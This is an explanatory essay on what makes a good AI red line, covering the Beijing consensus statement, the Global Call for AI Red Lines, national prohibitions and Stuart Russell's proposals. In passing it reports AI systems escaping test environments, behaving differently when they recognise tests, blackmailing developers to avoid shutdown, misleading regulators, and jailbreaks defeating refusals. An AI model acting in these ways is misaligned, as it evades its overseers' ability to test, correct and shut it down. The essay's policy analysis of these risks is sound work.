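# What makes a good red line for AI: clarity, verifiability, universality and timing

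## What an AI red line is and what it is meant to do

An AI red line is a limit, declared in advance, that AI systems or the people who build and use them must never cross, or that must trigger a strong response if crossed. Proposed examples include bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, on AI help with biological weapons, and on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea partly to arms control, where the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable and should be prohibited rather than managed.

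Writers on AI use "red line" in two ways. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, uses nearly the same definition. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, treats a red line as a threshold at which developers or governments must mount a large response. A company whose model reaches such a threshold takes on new duties but, unlike someone who breaks a prohibition, may have done nothing wrong.

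Much of the argument over AI red lines is about how much error to accept in return for a rule that is clear and easy to enforce. Road law involves the same trade-off. Many countries have both a speed limit and an offence of dangerous driving. The speed limit is a number that a camera can enforce, but it is fairly often wrong. A driver slightly above it on an empty motorway endangers almost nobody, while a driver who keeps to it on black ice may kill someone. The offence of dangerous driving is much closer to what legislators care about, but each case has to be argued in court, often after a crash.

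### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A use line limits what people do with AI. For example, the EU's AI Act restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A behaviour line limits what an AI system itself does, whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. Both examples come from *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by members of its council on the future of AI.

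A capability line limits what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose, among other lines, that AI "must not possess the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight mechanisms". On the road, a law against street racing is a use line, a requirement that a self-driving car never run a red light is a behaviour line, and a rule that mopeds must be unable to exceed a certain speed is a capability line.

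Legislators can draw different red lines against the same danger. To guard against biological weapons, they could forbid people to use AI to design a pathogen, require AI systems to refuse every request for such help, or forbid the release of a model that knows enough to be useful. The choice determines who must comply and what happens when a safeguard fails. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found phrasings, called "jailbreaks", that get around the refusal. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may also be able to remove the refusal training. If refusals fail in either way, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge can provide much less help.

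Capability lines also have a weakness, because a capability is not itself a harm. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, and say the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how good the defences are. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people make medicines. A developer can also cross a capability line with a model that has never left the laboratory or hurt anyone, which makes the line harder to defend politically than a ban on something visibly bad.

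Campaigners do not always distinguish behaviour lines from capability lines. The Global Call describes behaviours as what AI systems "can do", and its list of behaviour lines includes a ban on systems capable of replicating themselves without authorisation, which is a capability line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions with prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly restrict how people use it. About half of those use prohibitions are in binding law, and about half name some means of detecting violations. The international debate instead centres on capability lines, under which developers would have to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability.

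### Forbidding, triggering protections, warning

Some red lines prohibit an act outright, whatever precautions are taken, as the ban on AI control of nuclear launches does. Because an outright prohibition is so severe, it needs wide agreement that the act is unacceptable and a boundary that lawyers or rival governments cannot easily reinterpret. It also needs to produce few false alarms, meaning crossings that would not have led to serious harm. Each false alarm deprives someone of a useful product and weakens the line's authority.

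Other red lines are tripwires, capabilities that oblige the developer to have stated protections in place once a model has them. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Under the commitment, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

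Karnofsky argues that this design lets people who disagree about the future sign the same promise. Those who expect the capability to arrive soon get protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive have to do little more than test for it. That seems right as long as the test is reasonably accurate, but an oversensitive test would make the sceptics build protections too. A tripwire needs a test that gives a usable answer, protections written down beforehand, and enough time to build them. Unlike a prohibition, it does not require moral agreement, so people can accept a tripwire for virology without believing that knowing virology is wrong.

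A warning line requires even less. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings of AI scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes "early-warning thresholds", which are levels of capability that indicate a model may cross or come close to a red line. Models below such a threshold would need only limited testing, and models above it would need much stricter assurance. *AI red lines a research agenda* proposes a public website that would track how near AI systems are to developers' own danger thresholds. Because a warning leads only to a small response, such as a report or a closer look, false alarms can be fairly frequent as long as the line doesn't miss a real danger.

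A single threshold rarely serves every purpose of a red line well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that in a government-led AI project, the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Road engineers similarly put a rumble strip, which drivers can touch without being fined, at the edge of the lane and a crash barrier further out.

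### Rules before release and penalties afterwards

Governments can enforce a red line before a system is released, through registration, licensing, certification and compulsory testing, or after a violation, through consequences such as fines or liability for damage. Driving is regulated both ways, with driving tests and vehicle inspections beforehand and speeding tickets afterwards. The council members writing for the World Economic Forum expect use lines to rely mainly on penalties, as most limits on human conduct do. They expect behaviour lines to combine penalties with design requirements, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

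The case for acting beforehand is that some harms cannot be undone. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Collecting a fine requires a working court and a defendant who can pay. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to prove in advance, through a safety case, that their systems will stay within the line. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to show that the probability of failure is very low before they may start.

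Developers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, probably cannot supply such proof, as the essay concedes. The models' inner workings are too opaque, and a proper analysis might well show that the system would cross the line. The essay argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, not on what developers can currently manage. That position is coherent, but applied literally, it could keep many current systems off the market until someone finds another way to build or check them.

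The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a summary of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London, describes a less drastic scheme. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, licensed outside certifiers would check models against it, and a developer that failed the check could lose its licence to operate. The certifiers would still need a way to find out what a model can do.

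### Evaluations and proxies

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Capability lines depend on evaluations because a model's capabilities can't be observed directly. Karnofsky describes the ideal experiment for the weapons tripwire. Researchers would give determined people without expertise some time, money, basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. No one can run this experiment because it could lead to the release of a real weapon.

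Researchers can approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen but are similarly difficult, or have a human expert stand in for the AI over chat to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. They can also ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is quick and cheap and was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote. These questions are mainly useful for ruling danger out, because a model that does badly on easy ones is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may still be of little use in a laboratory.

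Evaluations can underestimate a model's abilities if testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and overestimate them if the model memorised similar problems in training. A newer problem is that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

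All of this makes an evaluation score a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger. Computing power is another. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since reversed, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. This measure is attractive because regulators can count operations without understanding the model. But participants in The Future Society's meeting noted that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold applies to fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Speed is also a proxy, but it has the advantage that the physics of a collision does not change from year to year.

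### Clarity, verifiability, universality and timing

A red line is clear when different observers, given the same facts, agree on whether someone crossed it. A speed limit, for example, is much clearer than a ban on "dangerous driving". Among AI thresholds, Jackson and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons as one that addresses the right concern but is too loose to enforce consistently. The essay on the OECD's site suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. However, one researcher in the interview study observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it moves from the abstract danger that motivated it. Another, formerly at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

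Verifiability means that outsiders can obtain the facts needed to tell whether the line was crossed. A line can be clear but hard to verify, like a speed limit on a private road with no cameras, where only the owner knows who obeys it. In military AI, a rule that a human must approve every strike seems clear, but The Future Society's participants pointed out that it is difficult to verify whether the human reviewed the decision or merely rubber-stamped it. Many of them feared that red lines without technical means of verification would become purely symbolic.

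Universality can mean universal agreement, where everyone accepts the line, or universal application, where the line binds everyone in every context. Either can exist without the other. A speed limit can bind drivers who hate it, and a town can agree unanimously on a limit that exempts ambulances. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) documents a failure of application from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a cyberattack test in two of ten attempts, OpenAI classed its capability as "High", and extra safeguards followed. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in six of ten attempts, but the result activated no protocol under Anthropic's scaling policy because the policy had no threshold for cyber capability.

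An early red line is set well before the harm, and a late one at or near it. The time between the crossing and the harm is the lead time. A warning sign far ahead of a sharp bend in a road gives every driver time to brake, but many will turn off before the bend, and those who slow down for nothing learn to ignore the sign. A sign at the bend itself warns only drivers who have reached it, when it is too late to brake. Similarly, an early AI line leaves time to act but will stop or burden some systems that would never have caused harm. A late line is accurate but may leave no time to act.

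Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Karnofsky's partial answer is a buffer that makes protections compulsory once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. Zeng and colleagues also want some red lines to lengthen the time between an AI system's failure and its worst effects, for instance by forbidding AI to change the operating rules of power grids and other essential systems without human authorisation.

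## The Beijing statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines

In March 2024, AI scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met for two days in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five lines, and each contains at least one word that two honest readers could apply differently.

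| Line | What AI systems must not do, or be able to do | Words open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve themselves, or create AI systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | "improve", "similar", "explicit" |
| Power seeking | Act to unduly increase their own power and influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | "substantially" |
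| Cyberattacks | Carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Consistently mislead designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the other lines | "consistently" |

"Unduly" is the hardest of these words to apply, because an observer first has to decide how much power an AI system ought to have. An agent that obtains extra computing power to finish a harmless job has increased its power, and a chatbot that answers persuasively has too, in a sense. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* raises both cases and suggests asking instead whether an action gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This test removes the moral judgement, but "substantially" is also vague, so an agent that saves useful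 notes for tomorrow might violate the red line.

People can disagree about "substantially" even when they agree on the facts. If a trial found that a model raised a novice's chance of designing a working weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, one regulator could call that a tripling, another could call it two extra successes in a thousand attempts, and both would be right. They would also have to settle who counts as a novice and whether the comparison group may use a search engine. The statement also refers to treaties, but the biological and chemical weapons conventions bind states, so it is unclear what an AI system would have to do to violate one.

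In the cyberattack line, specifying an amount of money would make "serious financial losses" fairly clear. "Autonomously" is harder to define, since a person may choose the target and leave the rest to the machine. The deception line refers to the other four, so any vagueness in them makes it vague too. It is also unusually hard to enforce, because regulators would tend to approve the systems that successfully misled them.

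The replication line is the clearest, at least for plain copying, an identifiable event that researchers have since tested for directly. The line on self-improvement is less clear. Participants in The Future Society's London meeting pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit will look arbitrary. "Explicit human approval" could mean that a person approves each copy, or that someone gave blanket permission at the start of a long job.

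The scientists considered the wording unfinished and wanted researchers to turn the lines into practical tests before any system came close to crossing one. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country would keep its access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That account comes from the meeting's hosts, and the officials' response was not a commitment.

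### What the Global Call asks for

Eighteen months later, in September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed.

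The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" against "universally unacceptable risks" and to have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. "Universally unacceptable" implies that everyone agrees on the danger. The signatories also want universality in a second sense, with every provider of advanced AI held to the same thresholds.

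The call describes dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to the loss of meaningful human control, but it contains no red lines. The organisers give ten examples in their FAQ, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on undisclosed impersonation of humans and on systems that people cannot immediately shut down. They add that the campaign does not endorse any of them, and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together.

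One of the organisers explained the omission in an online discussion after the launch. The organiser wrote that naming a specific line would probably have ended the project, and that even the core team was unsure how to word the lines. Some candidate wordings seemed likely to do more harm than good. The team also left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The phrase "losing meaningful human control" covered most of the same scenarios and was easier for politicians to accept.

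### The objection that signatories agreed to nothing definite

A critic in the same discussion replied that a call for unspecified red lines is close to a call for good AI regulation by the end of 2026, which hardly anyone would refuse to sign. People who wanted different policies could sign it and discover their disagreement later. The examples in the FAQ did not reassure the critic, who invented three more in the same style: bans on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, that communicate inaccurate things, or that take water from communities short of it. The critic considered all three terrible policies, but saw nothing in the organisers' idea of a red line that would exclude them. The critic argued that a red line needs a recognisable point at which drastic action follows, and that almost none of the FAQ's examples has one.

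The organiser answered that the call is narrower than the critic suggested. It is a call for an international agreement, for prohibitions rather than more testing, and for protection against particular dangers described in the text. On the missing trigger points, the organiser argued that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. In nuclear power and aviation, for example, the limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. That figure could have been ten times higher or lower, but having a number matters more than its exact value. A treaty could state the prohibition and leave the number to a technical body, which would revise it as the science improved.

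The point about arbitrary thresholds seems right. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres per hour, and speed limits work anyway. But a threshold has to be set on something people can measure, and nobody has an accepted way to calculate the yearly chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. The answer also doesn't address the complaint about the signatories. They agreed that there should be a limit, but governments will mostly argue about where to put it. That leaves a defence of having prominent people commit to the principle before negotiators fight over the wording. The organiser accepted that this fight could be painful.

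The FAQ adds to the uncertainty by merging behaviour with capability. A developer could comply with a replication line that limits behaviour by training a model not to copy itself, but a line that limits capability would rule out any model that could copy itself, however reliably it refrains. The capability version, which the FAQ uses, would cover many more models. Someone could support one version and oppose the other, and it is unclear from the call which one its signatories had in mind.

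### The lowest common denominator

The organisers argue in their FAQ that an agreement is feasible because red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They reason that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross borders. Their best example is the 2024 agreement between the leaders of the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

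Both governments probably gave up little in that agreement, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. Other red lines would require larger concessions. Two governments can both fear an AI-designed pandemic and still disagree about which laboratories inspectors may enter, or how useful a biology model may become before someone must stop work on it. Their shared fear narrows the range of rules they might accept, but they would still have to agree on one.

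In their FAQ, the organisers list a ban on mass surveillance as a line that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted. They also report that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. If a major government wanted those restrictions removed, support for the ban is weaker than the figure of 193 suggests. UNESCO's text is also a recommendation, and a state that disliked a strict reading of "mass surveillance" could adopt it and keep using its surveillance cameras.

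This kind of agreement often requires vague wording. Each state in a negotiation can ask to soften a line it dislikes, so the final text tends either to forbid only what nobody was planning or to contain enough words like "unduly" that each government can read it as permitting what it already does. A town meeting would agree unanimously that nobody should drive too fast, but would argue at length about a limit of 30 kilometres per hour on the high street. The Beijing scientists and the Global Call's signatories reached the first, more general kind of agreement.

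The FAQ also mentions the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which took a different approach. Coalitions of smaller states and civil society groups produced them although the largest military powers refused to join, giving up universal agreement in exchange for a stricter text. This approach is less attractive for AI because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so a treaty without those two countries would bind few of the leading developers. Its members would need some leverage over non-members, such as the condition on market access that the Beijing scientists proposed.

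### What the workshops found

The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months, with representatives of governments, AI companies and civil society. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time:

- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
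- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is some evidence of agreement, but not strong evidence, because people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are likely to have read the same statements beforehand, and the list contains subjects rather than lines. Nearly everyone can agree that children's safety matters without agreeing on what an AI system may say to a child. One of the six workshops was The Future Society's London meeting, held in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable conference. Its participants added to the list the autonomous control of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and human rights and justice, which covers political surveillance and sentencing by machine. The Future Society says the specific lines in its summary had notable support but not full consensus.

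The London participants spent much of their time on what would make red lines enforceable. For manipulation, they could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm, since effects vary between people and often appear late. For loss of control, they worried that models may behave well when observed but differently otherwise, and that governments would cite national security to pass off superficial oversight as compliance. They thought any universal red line on rapidly growing capabilities would require cooperation between the United States and China, which would be difficult to secure at present. Companies could also resist inspection by claiming trade secrets.

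A red line on weapons of mass destruction looked more promising, because treaties already forbid biological and chemical weapons. Several participants preferred to extend those treaties to AI through court rulings and official interpretations rather than negotiate new ones that might turn out weaker. But the treaties were written for states and weapons, and a court would still have to decide how much help from a chatbot would violate them.

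Participants strongly agreed that models should have to be tested by independent evaluators before release. They also broadly agreed that it would be wrong to wait for an ambitious treaty. They favoured smaller steps through existing coalitions and laws, such as safety conditions in government purchasing, rules for particular industries and model laws that countries could adapt. Meanwhile, regulators could check whether AI companies keep to the limits they have already set themselves. This advice is in tension with the Global Call, which The Future Society helped to launch. The call asks for working enforcement by the end of 2026, but participants widely agreed that durable enforcement could come only after governments had set the lines.

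### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

If red lines were already a common denominator, national rules should contain many of them. As a rough check, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. It finds 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of how it came about.

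The capability bans are also weaker than the use bans. Only a fifth are in binding law and two fifths name some way to detect a violation, compared with about half of the use bans for each. None of the 127 prohibitions, including the capability bans, specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect, although the international debate is mostly about such thresholds.

Enforcement looks weak throughout. 56% of the prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Detection mechanisms, where they exist, usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% of them involve a named outside monitor, or about eight prohibitions in the whole collection. Absolute bans, which are closest to what campaigners mean by a red line, do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 specifying no means of detection. The researchers explain that absolute bans mostly appear in criminal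 statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

The largest gaps are in the areas with the greatest potential harm. The researchers found one prohibition on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Loss of control gets more attention, but no two jurisdictions set the same limits. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously, an assessment framework in New South Wales limits self-replication and requires a kill switch, and Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions.

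The largest body of binding prohibitions in the study concerns surveillance and similar threats to rights, including EU bans on scraping facial images and on some real-time biometric identification. These fall outside the six areas the campaign's workshops converged on, although mass surveillance is among the FAQ's examples. Legislators have mostly passed bans where they already had a suitable kind of law, such as criminal law or online safety rules.

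The study does not cover the United States, China, or defence and national security, where some of the missing rules may exist. Even so, it is fairly strong evidence against the idea that states already agree on the most important lines and only need to write them down. One of its authors works at The Future Society, which had good reason to hope for a different result. The researchers conclude that negotiators would struggle to find national practice to build on in the most dangerous areas.

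### Diplomacy in 2026

The call sets the end of 2026 as the deadline for finishing negotiations, but in the FAQ the organisers propose only starting them by then. They suggest either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments that launches talks on a treaty.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid a shutdown. He also asked for independent verification, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. These two examples are much more definite than "unduly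 increase its power", since investigators can usually establish whether a system got out of a test. However, OpenAI had confirmed an escape of this kind in July, so a system had already crossed one of Türk's limits when he proposed it.

Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from more than 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, which appears on the Finnish president's website as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The German chancellor and the Canadian prime minister signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out its three requests:

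- AI companies should accept mandatory testing before release, including assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign. The proposed thresholds resemble warning lines more than prohibitions, because crossing one would lead to a meeting. Governments would still have to agree on where to set them. Several signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, are among the jurisdictions in the August mapping, in which no prohibition contained a capability threshold.

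In November the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement, acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation could manage the risks alone. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline is almost a year later than the Global Call's, and such a framework need not prohibit anything.

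With three weeks of 2026 left, governments were still saying they wanted an agreement, and the Global Call's deadline looked almost certain to pass without one. In December, EU ministers proposed a global agreement to control AI development after warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report. Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026), published on 8 December, matters because China had stayed out of the September statement. The last event on The Future Society's list of openings for 2026 is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

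## The World Economic Forum council's three properties, tested on nine candidate lines

In March 2025, six months before the Global Call, nine members of the World Economic Forum's council on the future of AI published their own account of what a red line needs. The best known of them is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Their World Economic Forum article names three properties that an effective and enforceable line would ideally have:

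- **Clarity:** the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation is a severe harm and clearly breaks society's norms.
- **Universality:** the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

Universality here means that a red line applies universally, not that governments agree on it. Obvious unacceptability combines two tests, whether an act breaks a norm and whether it does severe harm, and an act can meet one without meeting the other. Jumping a queue breaks a norm without doing severe harm, and traffic fumes do severe harm that most people tolerate.

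The members add the condition that a simple output filter, a program that scans a model's replies and blocks the bad ones, should not be enough to comply with a red line. A ban on printing one particular swear word would be clear and easy to apply everywhere, but a developer could quickly satisfy it with a filter and learn nothing about the model. To guarantee that an AI agent will never copy itself, the developer has to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), a submission to a US Senate forum, says that forcing this kind of research would be an important side effect of such rules.

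This condition may explain why defamation, which looks out of place beside weapons of mass destruction, is among the council's candidates and was already among Russell's examples in 2023. To guarantee that a model never invents a damaging claim about a real person, a developer would need to solve much of the general problem of models making things up. But a line that is hard to comply with also keeps more products off the market, and companies will fight it harder.

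### The nine candidates

The council's members discuss nine possible lines without endorsing any, and say that some lack one or more of the properties. Verdicts labelled "council" in the table are the members' own. The rest come from applying the council's definitions to each line's wording, and several of those are open to dispute.

| AI systems must not | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
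|---|---|---|---|
| Copy themselves autonomously | Mostly: copying is an identifiable event | Partly: one copy harms nobody by itself | Yes: few settings need unapproved copies |
| Break into computer systems | Mostly: depends on the owner's permission | Yes: already a crime in many countries | Partly: intelligence agencies do it |
| Advise on weapons of mass destruction | No (council): depends on who asks | Yes: could lead to mass death | Partly: some states have nuclear weapons programmes |
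| Physically attack people | Mostly: injuries are visible | Yes: violence is a severe harm | Partly: the wording allows a possible military exception |
| Impersonate a human | Mostly: visible in the transcript | Doubtful: many cases do little harm | Mostly: fiction needs an exception |
| Defame real people | No (council): the law has grey areas | Partly: ranges from embarrassment to ruin | No (council): laws differ |
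| Conduct unauthorised surveillance | No: "improper" needs a judgement | Partly: ranges from doorbell cameras to stalking | No: privacy laws differ |
| Disclose private information | Partly: "private" depends on context | Partly: ranges from a birthday to a medical record | No: legal duties to disclose differ |
| Discriminate | No: "inappropriate bias" needs a judgement | Partly: ranges from film suggestions to prison sentences | No (council): protected groups differ |

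Replication, break-ins and physical attacks do best, but none of the nine passes all three tests cleanly. The last four do worst, probably because they come from human law, where a court can examine each case afterwards and the answer may depend on the country. Russell gave the example of life insurance in a January 2026 webinar, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary. Some countries let insurers charge men and women of the same age and health different prices, so an AI system that did this would follow normal practice there but cross the discrimination line in countries that forbid it.

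### Weapons advice: unacceptable but unclear

Almost nobody defends helping terrorists build a biological weapon. The council objects to this line because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and background knowledge. Suppose a virologist, a student and an attacker all ask a chatbot how laboratories keep viruses stable in storage, and all get the same answer. The virologist learns nothing new, the student gets help with an essay, and the attacker, who has a laboratory but little training, may get past an obstacle. The council's wording forbids helping "malicious actors", so only the attacker's conversation crosses the line, but nobody could identify it from the transcripts.

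Other wordings avoid this problem but create new ones. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* refers to an "unauthorised user" instead of a malicious one. That is easier to check because a company can keep a list of authorised users, but someone has to decide who belongs on it. The essay also limits the ban to detailed, actionable assistance, but whether advice is actionable still depends on what the user already knows.

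Participants in The Future Society's London meeting suggested guardrails that stop AI systems generating any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that someone could use to make such a weapon. A regulator could apply this rule without knowing anything about the user, but the rule would also block a lot of ordinary chemistry. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cites researchers who used a repurposed drug-discovery system to generate 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Such a strict ban on content could have restricted the medical work along with the misuse.

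The wording that best matches the danger is therefore the hardest to apply, and the easiest wording to apply produces the most false alarms. A list of authorised users looks like the best compromise, at least for the most dangerous material, because it requires checking someone's credentials rather than judging their intentions.

### Impersonation: clear but not always severe

Someone reading a conversation can usually tell whether an AI system claimed to be human, without knowing the user's motives. A regulator could probably write a short list of exceptions for awkward cases, such as a chatbot playing a human detective in a game or drafting an email that the user sends under their own name. The rule also has to specify whom it binds. The essay on the OECD's site lists impersonation twice, once as a ban on people directing AI to mimic someone and once as a requirement that AI systems never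 present themselves as human.

Impersonation is less clearly a severe harm. The council says it undermines trust and can facilitate fraud, manipulation and emotional harm. A cloned voice that persuades a pensioner to empty a bank account does severe harm, but fraud is already illegal. A booking assistant that lets restaurant staff believe it is a person does almost no harm. The better argument for the line is that if people can never be sure whether they are talking to a machine, they may stop trusting calls and messages in general. That would be serious, but no single violation would cause it, and the council's criterion is about single violations.

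Russell seems to hold both views. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), a German newspaper, he listed impersonation with self-replication and bioweapons advice as things that common sense obviously forbids. But in the January webinar, according to Stellar Moments, he suggested that impersonation might be acceptable once a month, while the standard for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year, a rate about a billion times lower.

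Setting a different tolerance for each harm is sensible, and NDTV quotes Russell urging governments to do so. But a limit that a system may break once a month is closer to a quality standard than a red line. The limit would also need to be set relative to usage, since a chatbot with a billion users has far more opportunities to break it than one with a thousand.

### Russell's case for putting the burden on developers

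Russell proposes red lines because he thinks nobody can write down what "safe" means for a general-purpose AI system. He told Handelsblatt that safety is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless you want it to. AI systems have so many uses that nobody can list all the ways they might go wrong. Gu (2025) reports in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* that Russell made the same point in Hong Kong and added that people can still write down some things they definitely don't want AI systems to do.

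Russell (2024) develops this into a rule for regulators in *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers. The boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy, but regulators can define reasonably clearly some behaviours that are "way on the unsafe end". Developers should then have to prove before release that their systems will not engage in these behaviours.

In the talk, Russell distinguishes making AI safe from making safe AI. To make AI safe, researchers try to fix a system that nobody understands, which he compares to being handed the contents of an alien spaceship. Developers make safe AI by building it from parts they understand, so they can show in advance how the whole system will behave.

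AI companies object that they cannot make high-confidence statements about their models. Russell answers that this is a consequence of the technology they chose. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. In tests, the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The regulator tells the breeders to come back when they can show that the birds are safe, and nobody would think the birds' unpredictability justified a lower standard. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell said "so be it" if providers cannot show that their systems meet the criteria.

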